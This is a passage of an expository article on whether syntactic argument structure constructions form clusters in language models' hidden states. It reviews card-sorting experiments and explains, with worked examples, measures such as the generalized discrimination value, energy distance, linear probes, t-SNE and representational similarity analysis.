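# Syntactic constructions in the hidden states of language models: whether they form clusters, how clustering is measured, and what it shows

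## Constructions, verbs and the vectors inside a language model

In linguistics, a construction is a learned pairing of a form with a meaning or function. Words and idioms are constructions, and many linguists argue that sentence patterns are too, even those with no fixed words. "Chris threw Linda the pencil" and "Pat threw the keys onto the roof" use the same verb, but the first describes a transfer (Chris at least meant Linda to end up with the pencil) and the second describes a change of place. The most obvious explanation for this difference is the arrangement of phrases around the verb.

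A language model, a program that learns to predict words from other words, turns every sentence into long lists of numbers, called vectors. Since about 2020 researchers have asked whether those vectors reflect sentence patterns as well as vocabulary. They want to know whether sentences built like the one about Linda's pencil have vectors that lie close together, even when the sentences share no verb or noun, and if so, whether the pattern is responsible. Sentences with the same pattern often share other features, such as certain prepositions or a certain length, and these could produce the same grouping.

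### Four sentence patterns

Definitions of a construction vary in breadth. The linguist Adele Goldberg's 1995 definition, which Gries and Wulff (2005) quote in full in *Do foreign language learners also have constructions?*, includes a pairing of form and meaning only if some aspect of either is not strictly predictable from its parts or from other constructions. Goldberg (2013), in *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical Rules or Derivational Verb Templates*, requires only a learned correspondence between form and function. Her examples range from single words ("jacuzzi") through fixed idioms ("give the Devil his due") and partly open ones ("jog someone's memory") to patterns in which every slot is open.

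An argument structure construction is one of these open patterns at the level of the clause. It fixes how many participants a verb takes and what roles they play. Most of the research on language models concerns four of them, with the forms and meanings that Bencini and Goldberg (1999), in *Constructions as the Main Determinants of Sentence Meaning*, set out:

| Construction | Form | Meaning | Example |
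|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | subject, verb, object | X acts on Y | Anita threw the hammer |
| Ditransitive | subject, verb, first object, second object | X causes Y to receive Z | Chris threw Linda the pencil |
| Caused-motion | subject, verb, object, path phrase | X causes Y to move along path Z | Pat threw the keys onto the roof |
| Resultative | subject, verb, object, result phrase | X causes Y to become Z | Lyn threw the box apart |

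### Does the verb bring the pattern, or the pattern the meaning?

Traditional grammar starts from the verb. "Laugh" needs one noun phrase, "smack" needs two, and "put" needs a place as well. Fisher, Gleitman and Gleitman (1991), in *On the semantic content of subcategorization frames*, point out that the number of phrases a verb needs follows from how many participants the event involves. Lexicalist theories build on that observation. They hold that each verb's entry in the mental dictionary lists the arguments it takes, and that the shape of the sentence follows from the entry.

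In "he sneezed the napkin off the table", "sneeze" has an object and a path, although it normally takes no object. A lexicalist can explain this with a rule that derives a second verb from the ordinary one-participant "sneeze". The second verb has three participants (an agent, a thing that moves and a path) and means roughly "to cause something to move by sneezing". On the constructionist account, which Goldberg set out in 1995, there is only one "sneeze", and it keeps its ordinary meaning. The caused-motion construction adds the object, the path and the idea of causing motion.

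Goldberg's main objection to the rule is that it adds otherwise implausible verbs to the dictionary. To explain "this will Halle Berry her back to the B List", one of the examples she collected, a lexicalist would have to derive a verb of caused motion from an actress's name. She also has evidence for her own view. When experimenters asked people what the nonsense verb in "She mooped him something" meant, 60% answered "give", and the rest named other kinds of literal or metaphorical transfer. The construction also affects meaning when the verb is familiar. "Sam baked Pat a cake" requires that Sam intended Pat to have the cake, whereas "Sam baked a cake for Pat" can also mean that Sam was filling in for Pat at the bakery.

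The nonsense verb is weaker evidence than it looks. If sentence structure follows from verb meaning, as lexicalists hold, a listener can guess an unknown verb's meaning from the structure around it. The listener needs only experience with other verbs that occur in that structure, not a meaning stored with the structure itself. The baking example is harder to explain this way, though a lexical rule could still account for it.

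Verbs carry structural information. "She told him the story" is fine and "She explained him the story" is not, and general principles don't explain why. Verbs also differ in how often they appear in each pattern. In the British corpus data that Gries and Wulff use, speakers choosing between the ditransitive and the version with a preposition ("gave a book to him") put "give" in the ditransitive about 76% of the time and "sell" about 7%. McKoon and Macfarland, in *Event templates in the lexical representations of verbs*, found that people take longer to recognise verbs that describe more complex events, and longer to process sentences containing them, which suggests that speakers store an outline of the event with the verb. Goldberg accepts that verbs restrict the patterns they enter, but she disagrees with the lexicalists about whether the pattern has a meaning of its own.

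### Sixteen cards in four piles

Later studies of language models copy a card-sorting experiment. In 1970, Healy and Miller asked people to sort sentences by meaning, found that they went by the main verb more than by the subject, and concluded that the verb was the main determinant of sentence meaning. But they had compared the verb only with the subject. Bencini and Goldberg (2000), in *The Contribution of Argument Structure Constructions to Sentence Meaning*, compared it with the sentence pattern instead.

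They put each of four verbs ("throw", "get", "slice" and "take") into all four constructions, which gave 16 sentences, each on its own card. Seventeen participants sorted the cards into four piles by overall meaning. Because every verb occurs once in every construction, a person can sort purely by verb or purely by construction, and the closer a sort is to one of these, the further it is from the other.

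Seven of the 17 participants sorted entirely by construction, ten produced mixed piles, and nobody sorted entirely by verb. The experimenters scored the mixed piles by counting how many cards would have to move to reach a pure sort of either kind. The count runs from 0 to 12, because each pile in a perfect verb sort has one card from each of the four constructions, and three of those cards would have to move to reach a construction sort. On average, the mixed piles were significantly closer to the construction sort. This is contrary to what one might expect, since people tend to sort by a single dimension and the repeated verb is the easiest one to see.

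Bencini and Goldberg's sorting results should be interpreted with caution. They ran the task twice, and Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* that a change in the wording of the instructions produced significantly different results. Goldberg later concluded only that people judge the construction to be just as important to sentence meaning as the form of the verb. The word "form" matters because a lexicalist who believes in rules for deriving verbs counts four different verbs spelled "throw", and can say that participants grouped the transfer verbs together. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against the view that a verb's form determines what a sentence means than against lexical rules.

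The participants may also not have been sorting by meaning. *An ACT-R Model of Sentence Sorting with Argument Structure Constructions* (Fowles-Winkler and Michaelis, 2005) describes a computer simulation of a person doing the task, which reproduced the human sorts using only formal cues. Someone who knew no English could sort the cards perfectly by construction by counting words and capital letters. All four transitive sentences have four words, and all four caused-motion sentences have seven and contain "into" or "onto". The ditransitives and resultatives have five words each, but only the ditransitives name two people.

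Sorting by verb can be just as superficial. Martínez Vázquez (2004), in *Learning Argument Structure Generalizations in a Foreign Language*, had Spanish students of English translate the sentences before sorting them. One student put all four "got" sentences in one pile, although she had just translated "Laura got the ball into the net" with a Spanish verb for scoring and "Dana got the mattress inflated" with one for inflating. She evidently knew the sentences meant different things but still sorted them by their English verb.

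### Learners, and languages other than English

Several researchers gave English sentences of the same design to people who had learned English as a foreign language. Each score below is the average number of cards to move, so the lower score in each row marks the preferred way of sorting.

| Who sorted the English sentences | Moves to a construction sort | Moves to a verb sort |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Chinese learners (Liang, 2002) | 4.9 | 8.2 |
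| 20 students in Hamburg (Gries and Wulff) | 3.45 | 8.85 |
| 16 Spanish students (Martínez Vázquez) | 6.75 | 6.0 |
| 11 more Spanish students (Martínez Vázquez) | 5.8 | 6.9 |

Liang's is the sorting study that language model researchers cite most readily, because it shows a trend with proficiency. Liang tested 46 beginners, 31 intermediate learners and 33 advanced ones. The beginners preferred to sort by verb, while the advanced learners sorted by construction much as native speakers do. Baicchi and Della Putta (2019), in *Constructions at work in foreign language learners' mind*, ran the task with Italian learners of English at two levels of proficiency, and the more proficient group again relied more on constructions. This may reflect a general law that more exposure to a language moves a learner from words to patterns. Li and colleagues compared the learners to language models trained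 on different amounts of text.

Gries and Wulff also counted how often the Hamburg participants put each pair of sentences in the same pile, and ran a cluster analysis on the counts, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. This produced four clean clusters, one per construction. The resultative and caused-motion clusters merged first, then the transitive joined them, and finally the ditransitive. The first merge fits Goldberg's theoretical argument that the resultative and caused-motion constructions are closely related, which treats a change of state as a kind of change of place. But the ditransitive is the only one of the four with two objects, so its form could also explain why it merged last.

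Results outside English are mixed. The 40 participants in Kirsch's (2019) German version of the sorting task mostly sorted by verb and rarely by construction. When Martínez Vázquez had 16 native speakers of Spanish sort Spanish sentences, they made 30 piles by construction, 32 by verb and 2 mixed. In Baicchi and Della Putta's Italian version, learners of Italian preferred to sort by construction, and this preference was stronger among the more proficient learners.

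These differences are probably weak evidence about the languages themselves. Kirsch suspected that an earlier experiment had influenced the German participants. The sentences also weren't equivalent across languages. Spanish has no counterpart to the English caused-motion and resultative constructions, so Martínez Vázquez used two others, one for accidents ("A Juan se le rompieron los pantalones", roughly "Juan's trousers tore on him") and one for general properties ("china breaks easily"). Italian has no ditransitive, so the Italian sentences used a pattern with a preposition instead. German speakers also sorted English sentences by construction and German sentences by verb, which seems hard to explain with any simple account of what German speakers notice.

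### From a sentence to a vector

A language model has no grammar rules written into it, so it learns whatever it encodes about the ditransitive from predicting words. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2024) compares this task to the fill-in-the-gap exercises of language classes. This is why construction grammarians care whether constructions form clusters in a model's hidden states. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg, 2025) argues that people produce and understand new sentences through flexible, overlapping constructions rather than strict rules. If so, we should expect a model that has learned language well to form groups without sharp boundaries.

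A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which uses the current vectors to compute a new one for every token. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state there. The standard small version of BERT, a much-studied model, has 12 layers, and each hidden state consists of 768 numbers. "Threw" is the second word in both opening sentences, so BERT gives it the same starting vector in both. The two vectors differ from the first layer on because each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. By the middle of the network, the hidden state of "threw" could in principle reflect the whole pattern around it.

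Four kinds of model recur in this research:

- BERT (Google, 2018) is a Transformer, a network whose layers let every token's vector draw on the vectors of other tokens. Its training consists mainly of restoring masked words from the text on both sides.
- RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) has the same design as BERT and had a longer training on more text.
- Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) is a family of Transformers of different sizes that predict the next token from the preceding ones, with saved copies from many points in training.
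- An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a running memory forward.

All of them are much smaller than the models of 2026, but researchers keep using them because anyone can download or train one and inspect every hidden state. Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2024), in *Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in the Large Language Model BERT*, followed the four constructions through BERT's 12 layers. The same group then studied a simpler recurrent model in *Analysis of argument structure constructions in a deep recurrent language model* (2025). *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) examines BERT again, this time with sentences from published fiction.

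A language model computes hidden states for individual tokens, but a researcher comparing a five-word sentence with a seven-word one needs a single vector for each sentence. There are three usual ways to get that vector.

The commonest is to average. If a sentence has $n$ tokens and $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$, the sentence vector is

$$s^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

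Li and colleagues take this average at the second-to-last layer because they consider the last one too specialised for predicting words. The average is simple, but it includes everything in the sentence, even things one might prefer to leave out. In "Pat threw the keys onto the roof", "onto" makes up a seventh of the average, counting only the words, and each card with a caused-motion sentence has a similar word.

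Another option is to use the hidden state of a special token. BERT's input always begins with a marker that stands for no word, and its hidden state can absorb information from the whole sentence, though not necessarily the right information. BERT's original training used this hidden state to help predict whether one passage followed another, but RoBERTa's training dropped that task.

The last option is to use the vector for a single word, usually the main verb. This is useful for studying constructions because, when the same verb, such as "threw", appears in two sentences, any difference between its vectors must come from the context. But the context includes the neighbouring words as well as the construction, so using the verb's vector does not by itself rule out the possibility that a word such as "onto" causes the difference.

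The choice of vector also depends on the direction in which a model processes the sentence. An LSTM computes each word's hidden state from that word and the previous state, using numerical gates to control how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new word enters, and how much of the result passes on. *Neural Network Models for Implicit Discourse Relation Classification in English and Chinese* (2016) describes two ways to get a single vector from these states, either pooling them all or keeping only the last one, which in theory can encode the whole sequence. The last state is also a natural choice for Pythia, because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it. The verb's state is a poor choice for both models. At "threw", neither model has processed Linda, the pencil, the keys or the roof, so the two verbs' vectors differ only because one sentence starts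 with Chris and the other with Pat.

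## What counts as a cluster, and how separation is measured

Once every sentence has a vector, a researcher can ask whether the ditransitives lie in one place and the resultatives in another. Researchers talk loosely about "clustering" here, and they can mean any of three claims:

- The points form clusters without labels. Someone who had only the vectors, and no idea which sentence was which, would find groups in them that turn out to match the constructions.
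- The labelled classes are separate. Given the labels, two ditransitives are on average closer together than a ditransitive and a resultative.
- The construction is decodable. A trained classifier can recover it from the vector.

Decodability is usually the easiest of the three claims to establish, and a classifier can be perfectly accurate even when the hidden states form no clusters. Ramezani and colleagues nevertheless present a classifier's accuracy as one way to quantify clustering in BERT, so the three claims need to be distinguished.

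### Clusters without labels

Most measures start from the distance between two vectors. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine similarity depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Agglomerative clustering, which Gries and Wulff ran on their card-sorting counts, starts with every point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. Given four points on a line at 0, 2, 8 and 10, it joins 0 with 2 and 8 with 10, then joins the two pairs. The merges form a tree, which the researcher cuts at some height to get clusters. The researcher also has to choose whether to measure the distance between groups by their nearest members, their farthest members, or the average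 over all pairs. Defensible choices can produce different trees from the same vectors. Using the nearest members, for example, tends to string points into long chains.

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres, often at random, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With k = 2 and centres starting at 0 and 2, the same four points first split into {0} and {2, 8, 10}. The centre of the larger group then moves to 6.67, so 2 is now closer to the other centre, and the final groups are {0, 2} and {8, 10}. On real data, different starting centres can give different groups, so people usually run k-means many times and keep the result whose points lie closest to their centres. K-means also tends to find round groups of similar width,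 and may cut a long thin group in half.

k-means returns k groups whatever the data look like. Ask for four, and you get four, even from an even smear of points. (Bencini and Goldberg's participants were in a similar position, since they had to make four piles.) One check is the silhouette score, which Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use to measure how strong a clustering is. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which runs from −1 to 1. The groups {0, 2} and {8, 10} average about 0.75. A score near 0 means there is little separation between the groups.

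A clustering algorithm finds the strongest grouping in the vectors, which may have nothing to do with constructions. In the card-sorting sentences, the strongest grouping could easily be by verb. If sentences about cooking lie far from sentences about football, k-means will probably group them by topic. The vectors might still separate constructions well within each topic, so failing to find the constructions this way is weak evidence that the vectors don't separate them.

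### The generalized discrimination value

The generalized discrimination value (GDV) avoids this problem by using the labels. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues introduced it in *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) to track how well neural networks, mostly image classifiers, separate classes from layer to layer. Ramezani and colleagues later applied it to constructions.

Take $N$ sentence vectors with $D$ dimensions, each labelled with one of $L$ classes. The calculation begins by rescaling every dimension separately, so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/2:

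$$z_{id}=\frac{x_{id}-\mu_d}{2\sigma_d}$$

Here $x_{id}$ is the original value of sentence $i$ in dimension $d$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are that dimension's mean and standard deviation over all the sentences. Next comes the average distance between two members of the same class. For a class $a$ with $n_a$ members, this is

$$W_a=\frac{1}{n_a(n_a-1)}\sum_{i,j\in a,\; i\neq j}\|z_i-z_j\|$$

where $\|z_i-z_j\|$ is the Euclidean distance between the rescaled vectors of sentences $i$ and $j$.

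The average distance between members of two different classes, $a$ and $b$, is

$$B_{ab}=\frac{1}{n_a n_b}\sum_{i\in a,\; j\in b}\|z_i-z_j\|$$

The GDV is the average within-class distance minus the average between-class distance, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{GDV}=\frac{\overline{W}-\overline{B}}{\sqrt D}$$

Here $\overline{W}$ is the average of $W_a$ over all $L$ classes, and $\overline{B}$ is the average of $B_{ab}$ over all $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of classes.

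A one-dimensional example has two classes, {0, 2} and {8, 10}. The standard deviation of the four values is √17, about 4.12, and rescaling divides every distance by twice that, about 8.25. Before rescaling, the within-class distance is 2 for both classes, and the between-class distances are 8, 10, 6 and 8, which average 8. The GDV is therefore (2 − 8) / 8.25, or about −0.73.

Swapping two labels without moving the points gives the classes {0, 8} and {2, 10}. The within-class distance is now 8 for both, and the between-class distances are 2, 10, 6 and 2, which average 5. The GDV is (8 − 5) / 8.25, or about +0.36, which is positive because members of the same class are now farther apart on average than members of different classes. The only other way to split these points into pairs, {0, 10} and {2, 8}, also gives +0.36, and the GDVs of the three possible splits average exactly 0. In general,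 randomly shuffled labels give a GDV of 0 on average.

A good score is harder to define, because the lowest possible GDV depends on the number of classes. With two classes of equal size it is −1, reached when all the members of each class share one vector. Schilling and colleagues and Ramezani and colleagues both describe −1 as perfect separation, but most research on constructions uses four classes, and with four equal classes the GDV can't go below about −0.82. In the best arrangement, the four classes are equally far apart, like alternate corners of a cube. After rescaling, the cube's sides have length 1, so alternate corners are √2 apart, and dividing by √3 for the three dimensions gives about 0.82.

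Obvious clusters score well short of −1. Schilling and colleagues measured a GDV of −0.72 for two round clouds of points in two dimensions, with centres five standard deviations apart along each axis. When the centres were only one standard deviation apart along each axis, the clouds overlapped heavily and the GDV was −0.14. In networks they trained to classify images, the GDV improved rapidly over several layers, to about −0.4 for handwritten digits, −0.3 for clothing and −0.1 for a harder set of small photographs. By that standard, −0.3 would be a respectable score for a language model, which isn't trained to sort sentences by construction.

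The GDV's main weakness is that it is a single average, so it can hide pairs of classes that overlap. Suppose a model gave every transitive, caused-motion and resultative sentence the same vector, and every ditransitive sentence another. The first three constructions would be indistinguishable, yet the GDV would be about −0.58. Reporting the distance for each of the six pairs of constructions would show the overlap.

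### Energy distance

Energy distance compares two clouds of points by the same ingredients. Rakshit and Goldberg (2025), in *Meaning-infused grammar*, use it to compare two English ways of describing a transfer ("gave the boy the book" and "gave the book to the boy"). For samples $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$, they estimate its square as

$$\mathcal E^2=\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-y_j\|-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|y_i-y_j\|$$

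This is twice the average distance between the two samples, minus the average distances within the first and within the second. The true value is 0 if the two underlying distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The estimate makes small samples look more separate than they are, because the within-sample sums include each point's distance to itself, which is 0. Without any rescaling, {0, 2} and {8, 10} give 14, while the interleaved classes {0, 8} and {2, 10} give 2. The average over all three ways of splitting the four points into two pairs is 6, so the interleaved classes have a positive score even though they are less separate than random labels would make them on average. Researchers usually address this with a permutation test, in which they shuffle the labels many times and check how often a shuffled set scores as high as the real one. *Direction-Projection-Permutation for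 High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests (2013)* uses 1,000 shuffles.

For two classes, the GDV is exactly $-\mathcal E^2/(2\sqrt D)$ if the energy distance is computed on dimensions rescaled as in the GDV and leaves out the distances from points to themselves. Because the two measures are so closely related, agreement between them provides little independent confirmation.

Energy distance can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but it detects much less when the vectors have many dimensions. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, show that it then detects only differences in the averages of the two clouds and in their total variance. It would miss a difference between two constructions that lay only in which dimensions rise and fall together. It can also be positive for two clouds with the same centre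 if one is more spread out, so a sample of very varied transitives and very uniform ditransitives could give a positive energy distance even if both had the same centre.

### Counting sentences around random anchors

Rakshit and Goldberg also use a measure that depends on where sentences fall rather than how far apart they are. They average each sentence's token vectors, reduce the result to 150 dimensions with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions in which the data vary most), and scale every vector to length 1, so that all the sentences lie on a sphere. They then scatter 1,000 random points, called anchor vectors, over the sphere and assign each sentence to the nearest one. Counting the sentences at each anchor gives two lists of proportions, $P$ for one construction and $Q$ for the other. If $M$ is the average of the two lists, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

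$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The measure is 0 when the two constructions have the same proportion of sentences at every anchor, and log 2 (about 0.693) when they share no anchors. Rakshit and Goldberg average it over 20 random sets of anchors.

The divergence reaches its maximum once two constructions share no anchors, so two groups of sentences just either side of a boundary score the same as two groups on opposite sides of the sphere. Vector length also doesn't affect the measure, since the nearest anchor depends only on direction.

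Using many anchors can make the divergence high even when there is no underlying difference between two samples. Suppose two samples of 500 sentences each come from the same distribution, which spreads evenly over 1,000 anchors. Each anchor then gets half a sentence per sample on average. Most anchors that get any sentences get them from only one sample, so the divergence is about 0.43, well over half the maximum. Real sentence vectors concentrate around fewer anchors, which should lower this baseline, but measuring by how much requires a run with shuffled labels. Averaging over random sets of anchors makes the score steadier but doesn't remove the bias.

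The anchor method is adapted from Conklin (2025), *Information Structure in Mappings*. Conklin's version normally uses 50 anchors, and each vector contributes to all of them, with more weight on the nearer ones. Two neighbouring sentences therefore can't end up in entirely separate bins, so the result depends less on the number of anchors. In Conklin's tests on random data with a known spread, using k-means to make the bins was slightly more accurate, particularly in high dimensions, but far slower.

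### Linear probes, and decoding without clusters

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. For two classes it learns one weight $w_d$ per dimension and a threshold $b$, and predicts the first class whenever

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d h_d > b$$

where $h_d$ is the value of the hidden state in dimension $d$. Geometrically, it places a flat boundary between the classes. Telling four constructions apart takes several such boundaries. Ramezani and colleagues use a support vector machine, which looks for boundaries with as wide a margin as possible on either side.

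A probe can ignore dimensions that don't help distinguish the constructions, whereas a distance includes all of them. Suppose one of BERT's 768 dimensions is always +1 for ditransitives and −1 for resultatives, and the other 767 are random noise unrelated to the construction. A linear classifier that uses only the informative dimension never makes a mistake, and a probe can learn to do this given enough training sentences.

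The difference barely affects the GDV. After rescaling, each noise dimension adds 1/2 on average to the squared distance between any two sentences, or 383.5 in total. The informative dimension adds 1, only when the sentences belong to different classes. A typical within-class distance is therefore √383.5, or 19.583, and a typical between-class distance is √384.5, or 19.609. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √768 gives a GDV of about −0.0009. The nearest neighbours of a ditransitive are almost as likely to be resultatives as ditransitives, so these sentences don't form clusters in any useful sense, even though the construction is perfectly decodable.

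The GDV also stays well short of −1 when more than one dimension is informative. If 77 of the 768 dimensions separated the classes perfectly, it would be only about −0.07, and if half of them did, about −0.37. This qualifies a claim by Schilling and colleagues that embedding the data in more dimensions leaves the GDV unchanged. They tested this by copying an existing dimension, turning each point $(x, y)$ into $(x, y, y)$. Adding dimensions of noise instead would have moved the GDV towards 0.

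Classes can also form clean clusters without being linearly separable. Suppose one class occupies two opposite corners of a square and the other class occupies the remaining two, with many sentences tightly packed at each corner. There are four clusters, each containing only one class, but no straight line can classify more than three of the corners correctly. A construction could look like this if its sentences fell into two groups, such as ditransitives about giving objects and ditransitives about telling stories.

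| Arrangement of two classes | GDV | Accuracy of the best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 2} and {8, 10} on a line | −0.73 | 100% |
| Opposite corners of a square | −0.21 | 75% |
| One informative dimension in 768 | −0.001 | 100% |
| {0, 8} and {2, 10} on a line | +0.36 | 75% |

BERT's hidden states may resemble the case in the third row. From the second layer on, Ramezani and colleagues' probes identified the construction more than 90% of the time from any of the five tokens tested, even where the GDV indicated little clustering.

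A linear probe with 768 weights and a threshold can reproduce almost any labelling of up to 769 sentences, including a random one. High accuracy on a training set that small is therefore no evidence that the hidden states distinguish the constructions, and researchers have to test the probe on new sentences, preferably with new verbs and nouns. Even then, as Ramezani and colleagues point out, the probe could succeed by detecting something that correlates with the construction. If all the caused-motion sentences in a set contain "into" or "onto", a probe can score well by detecting the preposition. The GDV, energy distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence can also respond to the preposition, and only a better choice of sentences can rule that out.

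Schilling and colleagues object to using classifiers at all. They say that adding and training an extra layer distorts the network, while the GDV is "non-invasive". This objection seems too strong, because a probe can be trained on saved hidden states without changing the network. But they are right that the accuracy depends partly on the probe. A more flexible classifier could solve the square in the table perfectly, so "decodable" always means decodable by a particular kind of classifier with a particular amount of training data.

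### Why pictures mislead

Papers on this subject usually include scatter plots with one dot per sentence and one colour per construction. To make them, researchers reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which loses some of the information in the hidden states.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) places points in a plane so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. It generally can't preserve all the distances, although Ramezani and colleagues write that it does. At most three points can be equally far from one another in a plane, compared with 769 in 768 dimensions. MDS therefore has to shrink some distances and stretch others, so two constructions that overlap in the plot may be well apart in the full space. In the example with one informative dimension, an MDS plot would almost certainly show a single mixed cloud.

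The other common method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), tries to preserve neighbourhoods instead. It first gives every pair of points a neighbour probability:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm chooses a width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then moves dots around a page until similar probabilities computed from the dots match the original ones as closely as possible. Both the perplexity and the dots' starting positions affect the picture. Ramezani and colleagues set the perplexity to 100, and they say they can't tell whether the smaller groups visible inside their clusters are real or artefacts of t-SNE.

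A deeper problem is that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE picture. The constant puts the same factor in the numerator and denominator of the formula, and that factor cancels out. Suppose sentences in the same class are 1 apart and sentences in different classes are 3 apart, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance makes these distances 31.64 and 31.76, which lowers the silhouette score to 0.004 but leaves the picture the same.

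Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that any t-SNE picture, including one with perfectly separate clusters, could come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also show the reverse failure, where adding a single badly placed point turns a plot of two clear clusters into a shapeless blob. Starting from 200 points at equal distances from one another, they changed the distances by no more than about 1% and got strikingly different pictures.

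Earlier theoretical work proved that t-SNE shows round, well-separated clusters when the data contain them. Bergam and colleagues' impostor data also kept the order of the distances, so each point had the same nearest neighbours as before. A t-SNE plot can therefore be reasonable evidence about which points are near each other, and it is useful for forming hypotheses, but it is poor evidence about how far apart two constructions are. Switching to another method doesn't fully solve the problem, because a 2026 result by Snoeck and colleagues, which Bergam and colleagues describe, implies that any method with a fixed small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all datasets.

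### When a few dimensions dominate

A few dimensions can dominate the distance between two hidden states, even when it is computed in all 768 dimensions rather than measured on a plot. In many language models the hidden states are anisotropic, meaning they point in similar directions, so even two randomly chosen words have a high cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced this to a handful of "rogue dimensions" with values far from 0 and unusually high variance.

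One study ran an 85,000-token sample of Wikipedia through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions, and measured how much each dimension contributed to the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied over 99% of the average similarity. The study then removed the largest contributor from each layer and recomputed the similarities. In layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones, so one dimension had almost entirely determined which tokens counted as similar. Euclidean distance had much the same problem.

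This matters because the dimensions Timkey and van Schijndel found mostly responded to full stops and to the first position in the text, rather than to important information about language. Setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, although the mismatch between their influence on similarity and their influence on predictions was smaller in BERT.

Dimensions with very large values are a particular worry for constructions because they can turn differences in sentence length into apparent clusters. Suppose a researcher averages the token vectors of each sentence, including the final full stop. The full stop makes up a fifth of the average for a four-word transitive sentence, but only an eighth for a seven-word caused-motion sentence. If one dimension has very large values on full stops, it could separate the two constructions on its own.

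Standardization keeps a few dimensions from dominating the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varies equally. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarities agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after standardization in nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Scaling each vector to length 1 isn't enough either, because a dimension that dominates a vector before scaling still dominates it afterwards.

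The GDV includes standardization, but researchers have to add it themselves when they use energy distance, Jensen-Shannon divergence or the distance tables of representational similarity analysis. How much it matters varies a lot. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations (2024)* found that similarities in Meta's LLaMA 2 before and after standardization had a correlation of 0.96 for natural English sentences but only 0.65 for neutral ones.

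Standardization gives every dimension the same weight, however little it varies, so it amplifies noise if the low-variance dimensions are mostly noise. The GDV of −0.0009 in the example above comes from giving 767 uninformative dimensions the same weight as the one that separates the classes. If that dimension had varied much more than the rest, unstandardized distances would have shown the two classes clearly. It's therefore worth computing distances both ways and, if the constructions separate in only one of them, finding out which dimensions are responsible.

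## Comparing tables of distances: representational similarity analysis

The GDV tests one set of labels at a time. Even if the four constructions score well, the verb, sentence length or topic might explain the same distances better. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) turns each explanation into a table of predicted distances, so researchers can compare them all on the same sentences.

The researcher first computes the distance between every pair of sentences in the model, which gives a square table with a row and a column for each sentence. A second table of the same shape contains the distances that a hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is that the model groups sentences by construction, the entry is 0 for two sentences that share a construction and 1 for two that don't. The RSA score is the correlation between the tables, counting each pair of sentences once:

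$$r_{DC}=\mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\left(D_{ij},\,C_{ij}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the model's table and $C$ is the construction table. Bencini and Goldberg's 16 cards would give 120 pairs. A positive score means sentences with the same construction tend to be closer together.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating the ranks of distances, because most hypotheses predict only which distances are larger, not by how much. Spearman's correlation does this but favours tables with many tied entries. In one of their simulations, two crude tables of categories got higher Spearman correlations than the table that had generated the data. A 0/1 construction table would have the same unfair advantage over a graded table of topics.

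Nili and colleagues prefer Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub>. It is the number of pairs of entries that are in the same order in both tables, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. Because ties count toward the total, the score can't reach 1 when there are any. For the 16 cards, τ<sub>A</sub> can't exceed 0.32, even if every distance within a construction is shorter than every distance between constructions, so a score of 0.3 would be nearly perfect.

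### From brain scans to sentences

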